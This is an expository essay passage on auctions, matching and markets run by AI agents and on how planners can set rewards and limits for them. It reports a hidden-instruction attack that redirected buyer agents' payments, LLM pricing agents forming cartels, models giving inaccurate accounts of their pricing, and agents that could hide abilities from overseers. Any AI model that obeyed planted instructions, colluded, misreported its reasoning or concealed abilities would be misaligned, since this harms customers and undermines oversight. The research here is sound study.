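One defence is to fix the payment rule before the agents start, as in the protocol example, so that they cannot change it by behaving differently. They may still collude against the rule if the promised payment is too large. When both use the new protocol, they earn 2 in total. With a promise of 3, they could earn more by having one stay with the old protocol while the other collects the payment, and then splitting the money. This is a serious limitation for a planner that sees only the agents' moves, because it may need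 to promise larger and larger payments.

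## Automated bidders in advertising auctions

A web search or page view can trigger an advertising auction that lasts a fraction of a second, and one advertiser may take part in thousands a day. Most advertisers therefore give a goal to an automated bidder, which turns it into bids. This is now the prevalent way to manage a campaign, according to *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026). The case for truthful auctions assumes that bidders maximise profit, but many automated bidders have a different objective.

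### Goals instead of bids

In their 2024 survey *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, Google researchers Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bidder. A utility maximiser wants the largest difference between value and payments, the quasilinear goal that VCG assumes. A value maximiser wants as much value as possible, such as clicks or sales, within limits on spending. These limits can include a budget and a return-on-spend target, which requires the total value won to be at least a set multiple of the total payment. With a target of 1, the agent's total payment can't exceed the total value it wins.

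A value maximiser values savings only because they let it buy more. Suppose three ads are each worth 1 to an advertiser, and their prices in a second-price auction are 0.2, 1.5 and 3. A utility maximiser bids 1, buys only the ad at 0.2 and keeps 0.8. A value maximiser with a target of 1 can also buy the ad at 1.5, since it then spends 1.7 in total for a value of 2. It must bid more than the ad is worth to win it, so truthful bidding is no longer optimal, even in a second-price auction.

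The agent can still bid simply, by multiplying every value by the same number. In the example, a multiplier of 2 wins the two cheaper ads. This works because a winner's own bid does not affect its price in a second-price auction, so the multiplier acts as a cut-off that selects the ads with the most value per unit of money. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, derived the best multiplier. For a target of 1 and no budget, it is 1 + 1/α, where α is the extra value the agent could win if allowed to overspend by one unit. They proved that their bidding formula is optimal, apart from a few borderline ads, if and only if the auction is truthful for utility maximisers. The platform's truthful auction therefore makes the agent's problem easier, although the agent still does not bid its true values.

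Budgets have a similar effect outside advertising. *Inference Auctions* (2026) uses VCG to decide which requests a language-model server should process in each batch. Suppose a user has 3 credits, one request now is worth 2 and costs 1.9, and a later request will be worth 5 and cost 3. Bidding truthfully on the first request gains the user 0.1 but leaves too few credits for the later one, which would have gained the user 2. The paper therefore provides users with an automated bidder that accounts for their remaining budget.

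### Two slots and a loss of almost half

Suppose a platform sells two ad slots in separate second-price auctions. Bidder 1 values slot A at 1 and slot B at 0.1. Bidder 2 values slot A at 0 and slot B at 1. Both are value maximisers with a target of 1.

| | Slot A | Slot B | Welfare | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful bids | Bidder 1 pays 0 | Bidder 2 pays 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Bidder 1 uses a multiplier of 11 | Bidder 1 pays 0 | Bidder 1 pays 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

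Bidder 1 gets A free because it has no rival there, so it can pay more for B than B is worth to it. With a multiplier of 11, it bids 1.1 for B, beats bidder 2's bid of 1 and pays 1. It has won items worth 1.1 in total for 1, so it meets its target. Bidder 2 cannot win B back, because it would have to pay 1.1 for something worth 1. Neither agent can do better alone, so this is an equilibrium, but welfare has fallen from 2 to 1.1.

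If bidder 1 valued B at almost nothing, the optimum would be almost twice the equilibrium welfare. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved that the ratio can never exceed 2, so the price of anarchy is exactly 2. For return targets of 1, the proof compares the best allocation with the equilibrium in two parts:

- Some ads go to the same bidder in both. Their value is at most the equilibrium welfare. In the example this is slot A, worth 1.
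- Other ads go to someone else in equilibrium. The bidder that should have won each of them bid at least its value, so the winner paid at least that much. Since no bidder pays more in total than the value it wins, the lost value is also at most the equilibrium welfare. In the example it is bidder 2's 1, which is less than 1.1.

The theorem also covers budgets and other targets. It uses what the survey calls liquid welfare, the total of the most each advertiser could pay for its ads without breaking its limits. With a target of 1 and no budget, liquid welfare equals ordinary welfare.

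The bad outcome is only one of the possible equilibria. In another, bidder 2 bids 2 for B and bidder 1 bids 0.5, so bidder 2 wins and pays 0.5, and bidder 1 cannot afford to outbid it. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) shows that finding an equilibrium with close to the highest welfare is computationally hard, even when no bidder has a budget, so a platform may be unable to steer its bidders to one. Simple bidding algorithms may never reach an equilibrium. The survey describes cases with two bidders in which the starting multipliers determine which equilibrium is reached, and cases with three in which the multipliers cycle forever.

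### Reserves, first prices and randomness

The survey collects bounds for other auction rules. Those below apply to value maximisers with return targets and no budgets.

| Auction | Optimum divided by worst equilibrium, at most |
|---|---|
| Second-price or VCG | 2 |
| VCG with a boost equal to each bidder's value | 1.5 |
| VCG with reserve prices of at least 80% of each bidder's value | 1.2 |
| First-price, with any bids | 2 |
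| First-price, with one multiplier for all ads | 1 |
| Randomised truthful auction, two bidders | about 1.9 |
| Randomised first-price auction, two bidders | about 1.8 |

A reserve price, the least that a winner must pay, helps by limiting how much a bidder can overspend on one slot after winning another for free. If bidder 1 has to pay 0.8 for A, it can spend at most 0.3 on B, which is not enough to displace bidder 2. Reserves of this kind raise both revenue and welfare, but the platform has to estimate each bidder's value, and if it overestimates, the slot may go unsold. Platforms can attempt these estimates because their own models predict clicks and sales.

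An auction can also use the same estimates to boost bids. In *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (2021), the auction adds c times a bidder's value to its bid before ranking the bids, which guarantees at least (c + 1)/(c + 2) of the best welfare. With c = 1, bidder 2's bid of 1 for B counts as 2. Bidder 1's boost is only 0.1, so it would have to pay 1.9 for B, which is more than it can spend.

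In a first-price auction, the result depends on how flexibly agents can bid. An agent that must use one multiplier for all its bids cannot exploit slot A, because a multiplier of 11 would make it pay 11 there, but one that can choose each bid separently offers almost nothing for A and just over 1 for B, and the loss returns. If some bidders are utility maximisers, the first-price bound rises to about 2.19. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends the analysis to first-price auctions with reserves and to agents that differ in how much they care about payments.

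Budgets can make the first-price result much worse. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) finds that the ratio can be as large as the number of bidders. It returns to 2 if no single ad is worth more to a bidder than their whole budget, a mild condition when ads cost cents.

Randomizing the winner can improve the guarantee without estimates of value. *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (Mehta, 2022) proposes an auction in which the runner-up sometimes wins if the two bids are close. Suppose the runner-up wins a quarter of the time unless the top bid is at least double its own. Under the truthful payment formula for this rule, winning B for certain against a bid of 1 costs 1.125, slightly more than bidder 1 can spend, so bidder 1 has to leave B to bidder 2 at least a quarter of the time. The improvement is small, and the auction loses some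 welfare whenever it picks the wrong bidder.

Many search and shopping pages sell several positions at once. In a generalised second-price (GSP) auction, each winner pays a price based on the bid ranked just below its own. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) proves a bound of 2 for both GSP and VCG in shopping ads. The survey reports that the loss under GSP can be unlimited under a weaker definition of equilibrium, which requires only that no bidder would do better by bidding its plain values.

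### Lying to one's own agent

Value maximisers depart from truthful bidding because of their goals. Kolumbus and Nisan found that no-regret learners can also underbid, even when their goal is profit. When agents with values of 1 and 0.5 competed in second-price auctions, many of the loser's bids stayed well below its value, so the winner paid only about 0.27 on average.

This gives a weaker bidder a reason to deceive its own agent. Suppose user 1 values the item at 0.4 and user 2 values it at 0.5. If both tell their agents the truth, user 1 loses and gets nothing. If user 1 instead tells its agent that the item is worth 1, the agent wins every auction at an average price of about 0.27. User 1 then gains about 0.13 each time, and the item goes to the user who values it less.

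User 2 could exaggerate too, but its agent would then have to outbid one that treats the item as worth 1. The average price would be more than 0.5, so user 2 is better off losing. The user with the lower value can therefore always win in equilibrium. Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues later showed that the runner-up can fail to learn truthful bidding in every deterministic truthful auction, so the problem is not limited to the second-price rule.

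The result reverses in first-price auctions for a common class of learners called mean-based, which rarely repeat bids that have earned less on average than others. If the bids of two such agents stabilize, the agent with the higher reported value wins and pays about the other's reported value. Their users are then in effect in a second-price auction, so each does best by reporting their true value to their agent.

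No-regret learning alone does not guarantee this. Suppose both users value the item at 1, and their agents always bid the same amount as each other, spending equal time at 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. Each agent earns about 0.27 per auction. A fixed bid just above any of these levels would earn slightly less, so neither agent has any regret. The platform collects an average of only 0.46 per auction instead of 1.

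Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, show that the incentive to misreport extends well beyond auctions. One of their cases, two firms choosing how much to produce, has the same mathematical form as the untaxed server, where a unit of work is worth 12 and each agent settles on a load of 4 and earns 16. Suppose owner 1 tells its agent that a unit is worth 15. The agent raises its load to 6, the other agent cuts its load to 3 in response, and owner 1 earns 18 at the true value of 12. Agent 1 could not have found this gain by itself, because it treats the other agent's load as fixed.

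If both owners manipulate their agents, each reports 14.4, the loads rise to 4.8, and each owner earns 11.52. Both owners would earn more if both reported honestly, but neither gains by being the only one to do so.

Owners of value maximisers can also misreport their targets and budgets. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work showing that neither a first-price nor a second-price auction prevents this. The welfare loss depends on what owners can tell their agents. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) proves that when advertisers choose their declared budgets strategically, every pure equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible liquid welfare. If they can declare only a value per click or a return target, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

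### When learners settle on low bids

Agents may also learn to keep prices low without being told to. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two Q-learning agents that both valued an item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each of the 1,000 simulations ran for a million auctions. The agents ended up bidding 0.95, the competitive level, in second-price auctions, but average revenue in first-price auctions was only 0.24.

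The agents kept no record of past bids and could not communicate, so Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations for the low bids in the first-price auction. Bidding stayed competitive in auctions that charged a mixture of the first and second prices, weighted mostly toward the lower bid. These auctions have no dominant strategy, so the second-price auction's dominant strategy was not necessary for competitive bidding. Restricting the agents to small changes in their bids made little difference, which suggests that the low bids did not result from trouble finding profitable ones. The starting point did not explain the result either, because when both agents began at 0.4, the second-price bids climbed back to the competitive level and the first-price bids stayed low.

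The best-supported explanation is that a first-price winner earns more by winning by as little as possible. Suppose both agents bid 0.2, so each wins half the time and earns 0.4 on average. One tries 0.25, wins every time and earns 0.75. The other starts losing, experiments, and eventually also bids 0.25. Each now earns 0.375, less than the 0.4 it recorded at 0.2, so both tend to drift back. In a second-price auction, lowering a winning bid saves nothing, so there is no such downward pressure. When Banchio and Skrzypacz pushed the agents to explore low bids, second-price bids fell too.

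The remedy is to tell bidders after each auction what bid would have won. An agent can then work out what every possible bid would have earned. While its rival bids 0.25, the agent sees that a bid of 0.2 would earn nothing, so it no longer returns to 0.2 because it remembers what that bid used to earn. In the simulations, agents that used this information bid competitively.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real markets. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) links the low revenue to specific implementations in which both bidders use the same kind of Q-learning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices and cites work in which enough random exploration prevents collusion.

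In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) identify a broad class of learners that provably compete when two sellers set prices. These learners almost never choose an action if some single alternative would have done better in nearly every past round. The class includes many standard no-regret algorithms, but not Q-learners that consider how today's price will affect tomorrow's competition, because those can accept a loss now for a later gain. Nisan and Zerah expect that sufficiently clever agents could collude for the same reason.

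Their theorem offers little protection in a second-price auction. Kolumbus and Nisan's losing agent belongs to this class, yet it keeps bidding low. Once it always loses, all of its bids earn zero, so no alternative does better. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that when agents can pay each other, a high-value bidder can pay its rival to bid low, and the platform's revenue can fall to zero.

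### Choosing which agent to send

Before bidding starts, each owner chooses its agent's model, prompt and tools. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat these choices as a separate game and propose that a mediator should influence it. In the two-slot auction, for example, bidder 1 makes a profit of 0.1 with a value-maximising agent but would have made 1 with a truthful one, so the value-maximising agent is the wrong choice for an owner that wants profit.

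Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in which two owners send agents to negotiate a contract. Each owner can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and owner 2 can add a market-price tool that improves its bargaining position. In the only equilibrium, both use cheap models, owner 2 adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would earn 3.91 and 4.23.

Banning the tool raises total welfare from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the game, though both owners still choose cheap models. Owner 1 then earns 4.62, but owner 2 earns 3.85, slightly less than before. Owner 2 would therefore object unless owner 1 or the mediator paid it at least 0.05.

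They also used data from bargaining games between 13 language models. Without a mediator, total welfare in equilibrium was about 0.073. Allowing only Google's Gemini models, excluding one older model, raised welfare by about 11%. When that older model was also allowed, there was a second equilibrium with lower welfare than under no restriction. A scheme that recommended pairs of models, and gave owners vouchers when both followed the recommendation, raised welfare by about 30%. The vouchers cost about a third of the gain.

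To design either scheme, the mediator has to know how every pair of models performs, and new models would soon make that information out of date. Welfare here also covers only the two owners. If they were sellers agreeing on a price, a mediator that served them well would harm their customers.

### The rules platforms use

Google uses different auction rules in different markets. For search ads, Google's *The ad auction* describes a system that finds the ads matching a search, removes ineligible and low-quality ones, and orders the rest by Ad Rank. This score combines the bid with the quality of the ad and its landing page, the context of the search and other factors, so a lower bid can win a higher position. According to Google's *Ad Rank thresholds*, the price of a click depends on the advertiser's Ad Rank, the thresholds and the competition. An advertiser with no eligible rival pays the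 reserve price, whereas in a first-price auction it would pay its full bid.

Google Ad Manager switched from second-price to first-price auctions in 2019 for display ads on other companies' websites. Banchio and Skrzypacz quote Google's announcement that it would also tell buyers, after each auction, the minimum bid needed to win. In their simulations, giving bidders this information restored competition. Twitter moved its auctions for mobile apps to first-price in 2020, according to the survey.

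Google says its thresholds for search ads are meant to give proper weight to users' experience, advertisers' bids and the value that advertisers place on engagement. Its stated aim is therefore broader than revenue or advertisers' welfare alone. Reserve prices also bring in revenue, so we cannot tell from the rules how Google trades these aims off.

The survey argues that revenue and liquid welfare largely coincide when bidders are value maximisers, because they spend until they reach a limit. This is true of the totals once bidders reach that limit, but a change in bidding can raise one and lower the other. In the two-slot example, the platform's revenue rises from 0.1 to 1 while welfare falls from 2 to 1.1.

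Liquid welfare also leaves out the people who see the ads. Suppose bidder 2 is absent and an ad in slot B would annoy users, a harm worth 1. VCG can charge bidder 1 for this harm, and a utility maximiser would then leave B empty. A value maximiser still buys B for an ad worth 0.1 to it, using its spending room from slot A to pay the charge of 1. Total welfare, including the users', falls from 1 to 0.1, and the ratio of the first figure to the second grows without limit as the ad's value shrinks. The survey reports that suitable reserve prices put a limit on this ratio again.

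A platform that also supplies the bidding agent has a further conflict of interest, because it may earn more when the agent spends freely. Kolumbus and Nisan expect other companies to offer better agents if a platform's own agent serves the auctioneer instead of the advertiser. Independent bidding tools exist, but an advertiser can judge them only if it can measure what its ads are worth.

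## How language models behave under payment rules

Suppose a slot is worth 10 to an agent in a second-price auction, and the agent bids 7. It may wrongly believe that the winner pays its own bid. It may understand the rule but think the slot is worth only 7. Or it may be following some other aim, such as an instruction to be careful with money, and give little weight to its own gain. The planner sees a bid of 7 in every case, but a clearer explanation of the rule would help only in the first.

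### Bidding by the wrong rule

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) put language models into second-price auctions with three bidders, each with a random value between $0 and $49. They chose four older models that still made mistakes. All four underbid on average, whereas people in laboratory experiments tend to overbid.

| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bids | Average bid minus value, rising price |
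|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

The sealed-bid averages come from 150 bids per model. Each model wrote a short plan before bidding, and its bids closely matched its plans. The most common plan was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o bid 82% to 88% of its value on average whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. Changing the payment rule would therefore have had very little effect on this model's bids.

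The rising-price column shows the effect of a simpler format with the same allocation and payment rule. The price rises in small steps, and at each step the agent chooses to stay or leave. If the slot is worth 10 to the agent and the price is 8, leaving now earns nothing, and staying until the price reaches 10 can't earn less than that. The agent can see that staying is safe without working out what its rivals might do.

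Explaining the auction to the models also helped. Telling them that a bid determines whether they win, but not what they pay, cut the average size of their errors from $3.20 to $1.95. Describing what happens after a winning bid and after a losing bid cut it to $1.29. This evidence is only moderately strong, because neither effect remains significant at the 5% level after correction for all twenty prompts that Zhu and colleagues tried. Asking the models to predict their rivals' behaviour made the errors larger. Asking them to consider the worst case made them write about worst cases much more often but did not detectably improve their bids, so a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether it will bid well.

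More capable models did well without this help. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of just $0.03, and many of their plans included a proof that truthful bidding is best. But a change of wording could still cause errors. When the prompt described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. Many of its plans treated the auction as first-price and correctly derived the best bid for that format, which is two thirds of the bidder's value when there are three bidders. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

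Zhu and colleagues published these results in September 2026, before that autumn's leading models came out. Their auctions also sold only one item, and VCG payments for several items are harder to work out than a second-highest bid. Near-perfect bidding in one-item auctions is weak evidence of how well models would bid on several items.

### Truthful reports without money

Matching mechanisms assign people to places, such as pupils to schools, without payments. In deferred acceptance, applicants first apply to the school they like most. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. Being rejected does not hurt an applicant's chances elsewhere, so a truthful ranking is a dominant strategy.

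Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested GPT-5.2 (with its reasoning mode off) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each market had five applicants and five places, and they ran each setting 100 times. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible for an agent to find a lie that would benefit it.

| Mechanism | Is truth a dominant strategy? | Truthful models | Truthful people |
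|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The efficiency-adjusted version gives some applicants better places, but applicants can then sometimes benefit from lying. In random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in random order from the places that remain. The figures for humans under this mechanism come from experiments with different instructions, so that comparison is less exact than the other two.

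Models were not always truthful even when truth was a dominant strategy. Truth is also a dominant strategy in top trading cycles, where applicants in effect exchange their priorities at different schools. Yet Gemini's rate of truthful reports was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that complicated rules may confuse the models or lead them to reason too much about strategy. GPT-5.2 was also less truthful when the prompt described job seekers and companies instead of pupils and schools, even though the rules were the same.

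The models could exploit the Boston mechanism, which makes acceptances final at every round, so a truthful applicant can lose its second choice while trying for its first. They often misreported their preferences, and in several roles this usually got them a place at least as good as honesty would have. Under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, misreporting often got them a worse place than honesty would have.

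Rules also produced stable matches more often than most negotiation did. A match is stable if no applicant and place prefer each other to what they have. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86% of trials in every setting, compared with at most 60% when agents negotiated in randomly assigned pairs. When applicants could choose whom to approach, negotiation did as well as deferred acceptance only for certain sets of preferences.

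The models sometimes named the mechanism and its dominant strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither, so they may have been recalling a textbook result instead of working out the incentives. A planner with a new payment rule could not count on such recall and would have to explain the rule well. When Zhu and colleagues told their four older models that a rejection only moves an applicant to its next choice, the share of school pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 4.2% to 0.2%.

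### Agents that misjudge their own abilities

An agent that understands an auction can still bid badly if it does not know what a job will cost or whether it can complete it. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan gave six models 93 software repairs from real projects. Before each repair, they asked the model to estimate its chance of success and how many tokens it would use.

They then calculated each bid from these forecasts, so the models did not need to understand the auction. A bid was the lowest payment for success at which the model expected to break even, given a $2 penalty for failure. Each model faced a random maximum price between $0 and $1 instead of a rival. If its bid was below that price, it got the job at that price.

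| Model | Average forecast of success | Actual success | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
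| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

To see why GPT-5.2 won so rarely, suppose an attempt costs $0.10. At its true success rate of 80.6%, it would break even at a payment of $0.61. If it expects to succeed only 63.2% of the time, it asks for $1.32, more than any price on offer.

Only the two Claude models made more accurate forecasts than they would have by always giving their average success rate. All six models underestimated how many tokens they would use. Gemini predicted about 1,800 per task and used about 56,000.

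Fradkin and Krishnan showed each model a summary of its record on the other tasks. The average forecast rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual success rate of 79.0%, but average profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082. The summary brought the models' overall confidence closer to their average success rate, which a planner could find without an auction, but it gave them little help in predicting which tasks they would fail.

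A truthful mechanism does not solve this problem. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* proves that honest reporting can be a seller's best strategy given its beliefs, but those beliefs may still be wrong. To address this, Gemp and colleagues trained small networks to set the bids instead of asking the language models for them.

Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models bid for 50 of the repairs in a working market, with up to two attempts at each. The models solved 29, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 alone in the same software. But in a second run they solved only 23, partly because the overconfident Gemini won too many jobs. The total was 27 when a central model assigned the work, and 28 in a market whose bidders had seen their past records. Since two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, these results cannot show which method is best.

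Newer models have since replaced all six, and *MarketBench* does not show whether the new ones forecast their own performance more accurately. Greater programming skill does not necessarily improve these forecasts. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 solved the same share of the tasks, but Gemini's forecasts were much worse.

### Agents that neglect the payoff

A prompt can make an agent act in ways that lower its payoff. When Zhu and colleagues told their older models to be risk-averse, the average bidding error rose from $3.20 to $4.71. Even a cautious bidder has no reason to bid below its value in a second-price auction, because it never pays more than it bids. An owner who adds "be careful with money" to an agent's instructions could therefore lose money.

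*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested whether agents search for the best deal. Agents acting for customers had instructions to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. They contacted agents acting for restaurants or building contractors, asked about prices and services, and placed orders. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and each experiment ran five times.

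When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible consumer welfare. Welfare was lower when they had to search for themselves, and it fell further with longer lists of results. In one restaurant market, increasing the list from 3 to 100 businesses reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

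Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses, and all the models favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. An agent that habitually takes the first offer will miss better ones, though it loses nothing when the offers are equal. In such a market, a seller gains more by answering quickly than by lowering its price. A tax or bounty that works by changing prices would then have little effect on what the agents buy.

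This may reflect limited ability more than indifference to price. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business on its list but did not get better results from longer lists. A platform could remove the advantage of speed by holding all the offers and showing them together, although the agent would still have to compare them.

Sellers could also influence some buyers without offering a better deal. Fake awards and reviews drew extra payments from weaker models, and hidden instructions in a business's description often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send that business all their payments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these tricks, but it was among the models most likely to take the first offer.

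### Price wars

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms that sold the same product for a year. Firms paid $1 per unit, a daily overhead and a tax on their cash. Customers compared a few firms and bought from the cheapest. A firm that ran out of money left the market for good. The simulation ran three times for each setting.

When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt. Firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and the survivors then charged about three and a half times the unit cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, and their average price was $1.94.

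Karten and colleagues treat the price wars as a failure of the agents, but selling at a loss might also be a gamble on outlasting rivals and then charging a monopoly price. The bankruptcies alone do not show whether the agents neglected their profits or pursued them too aggressively.

The first remedy combined an instruction to keep prices above cost, whatever competitors did, with a review of the firm's best past decisions. When customers compared three firms, it cut Gemini's bankruptcy rate to 7%, but only if all five firms had the instruction. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms still went bankrupt with every model.

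The second remedy was to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on simulated markets. During training, the survival rate rose from 21% to 87%. The survival rate of untrained competitors in the same markets also rose, from zero to 68%. The trained agent's opponents were fixed copies of the original model, so it has not been tested against rivals that adapt to it.

Unlike a tax, this training changes the agent's goal instead of the payoff from pursuing it, so the planner must choose the right goal. Karten and colleagues' overall score rewards stable prices, surviving firms, profits and resistance to fraud, but it does not count what customers pay. The trained firms settled on charging about $2, twice the unit cost, and a cartel could also score well.

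A second simulation tested fraud by a seller using false names, a tactic that can also defeat VCG. The seller controlled up to nine of the twelve accounts in a used-car market and replaced any account whose reputation collapsed. Honest sellers kept near-perfect ratings, but buyers made little systematic use of the ratings. With nine false accounts, the fraudster took 10% to 17% of revenue. With six, prompting Gemini buyers to check prices, descriptions and reputations reduced the fraudster's share by about 30%. Training raised the detection rate only from 88% to 92%.

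### Collusion

In other experiments, prices were too high from the start. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues on whether language models that set prices will keep them above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. In a newer test of nine models, *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that some did, keeping prices above the Nash equilibrium of the pricing game, including one that did so with both two and three sellers. Karten and colleagues also cite Vending-Bench Arena, a contest between businesses run by language models, in which leading models in effect formed price cartels.

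It is unclear why some markets produce cartels and others price wars. The experiments differ in the number of sellers, what each can see and whether firms can go bankrupt. The model matters too, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the price war that ruined most of the Gemini firms under identical rules. A finding about one model in one market is therefore a poor guide to how another model will behave.

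Collusion differs from the mistakes in the auctions because an agent that colludes may understand the rules, know its costs and pursue its profit very well. Better explanations or more accurate forecasts would not stop it from colluding, and could help it do so. Warnings in the prompt were often too weak to prevent collusion in Huang and colleagues' simulations.

Reading the agents' reasoning is not a reliable safeguard either. In Lee and Park's test, the most collusive model openly reported its intention to cooperate, but its account of how it set prices was inaccurate. The model with the most accurate account also kept prices above the equilibrium level. A planner therefore has to watch the prices themselves. To tell whether they are too high, it needs the sellers' costs, which it usually doesn't know.

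## Agents whose goals and abilities the planner does not know

A payment influences an agent only if the agent values it. Suppose an agent loses 3 units of value by choosing a cleaner action. If it values each credit at 1 unit, a payment of just over 3 credits is enough. If it values each credit at 0.5 units, the planner has to pay more than 6. An offer of 4 credits would fail in the second case, but it would also fail if the agent couldn't perform the cleaner action, so the planner couldn't tell from the failure whether the agent was unwilling or unable.

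In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann and colleagues model a planner who does not know an agent's preferences, what actions it can take or what information it has. Their framework covers an agent that values credits at half their face value, because it behaves like one that values them in full but has private motives twice as strong. If an agent ignores rewards, the planner can influence it only by blocking some of its actions.

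### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

An agent can hide an ability by leaving a hard task undone, but it can't demonstrate an ability it lacks. Bergemann and colleagues compare an ability to a certificate that its holder can withhold but not forge. This leaves the planner with fewer false reports to deter.

A planner could test an agent, interview it, put it on probation or offer it a menu of contracts. By the revelation principle, any outcome these procedures can achieve in equilibrium can also be achieved by a mechanism in which the agent reports its type, the planner recommends what to do, and the agent does best by reporting honestly and following the recommendation. The planner therefore needs to consider only mechanisms of this form. The principle does not guarantee that honesty is the only equilibrium.

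Whether rewards can produce a given behaviour depends on a monotonicity condition. Suppose an agent learns whether a data set is clean or corrupt, and the planner wants it to use clean data and discard corrupt data. The planner sees what the agent does but never learns the state of the data. If the agent gains 5 from using clean data and 2 from using corrupt data, any reward between 2 and 5 for discarding will work. If it instead gains 2 from using clean data and 5 from using corrupt data, the reward would have to be at least 5 to make it discard corrupt data and at most 2 to stop it from discarding clean data, so no reward does both, however much the planner can spend.

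In general, reshuffling the desired actions among the situations must not increase the agent's total private gain. The same test applies to reports, except that the planner can ignore reports an agent is unable to make. If the planner later learns whether the data were clean, it can remove the difficulty by setting a separate reward for each case.

Permissions follow a similar logic. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, the right action is a number between 0 and 1 that the agent observes and the planner does not. The agent prefers a number higher than the right one by some amount, its bias, so the planner caps its action. If the planner knew the agent's bias and the limit of its ability, it would set the cap at 1 minus the bias or at that limit, whichever is lower.

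Suppose a weaker agent can act up to 0.8 and has a bias of 0.1, while a stronger one can act up to 1 and has a bias of 0.4. The ideal caps are 0.8 and 0.6, but the stronger agent could pretend to be the weaker one to get the looser cap. The cap therefore must not fall as demonstrated ability rises. If the two agents are equally likely, the planner does best by giving both a cap of about 0.71, and testing them doesn't help. If the biases are swapped, the ideal caps are 0.6 and 0.9. The weaker agent can't pass the stronger agent's test, so the planner does as well as if it knew each agent's ability and bias. Whether testing helps depends on whether more capable agents are more or less biased, which the planner may not know.

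### Scoring agents against each other

A planner that cannot check an agent's report against the facts may be able to check it against another agent's report. Suppose two agents inspect a data set that is equally likely to be clean or corrupt. Exactly one of them sees a fault if the data are corrupt, and neither does if they are clean. The planner wants to use the data only if they are clean, but both agents want them used regardless.

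An agent that sees no fault believes there is a two-thirds probability that the other agent saw none either. An agent that sees a fault is certain that the other saw none. The planner can therefore treat each agent's report as a forecast of the other's report and score the forecast for accuracy.

| Agent's report | Score if the other reports no fault | Score if the other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
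| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

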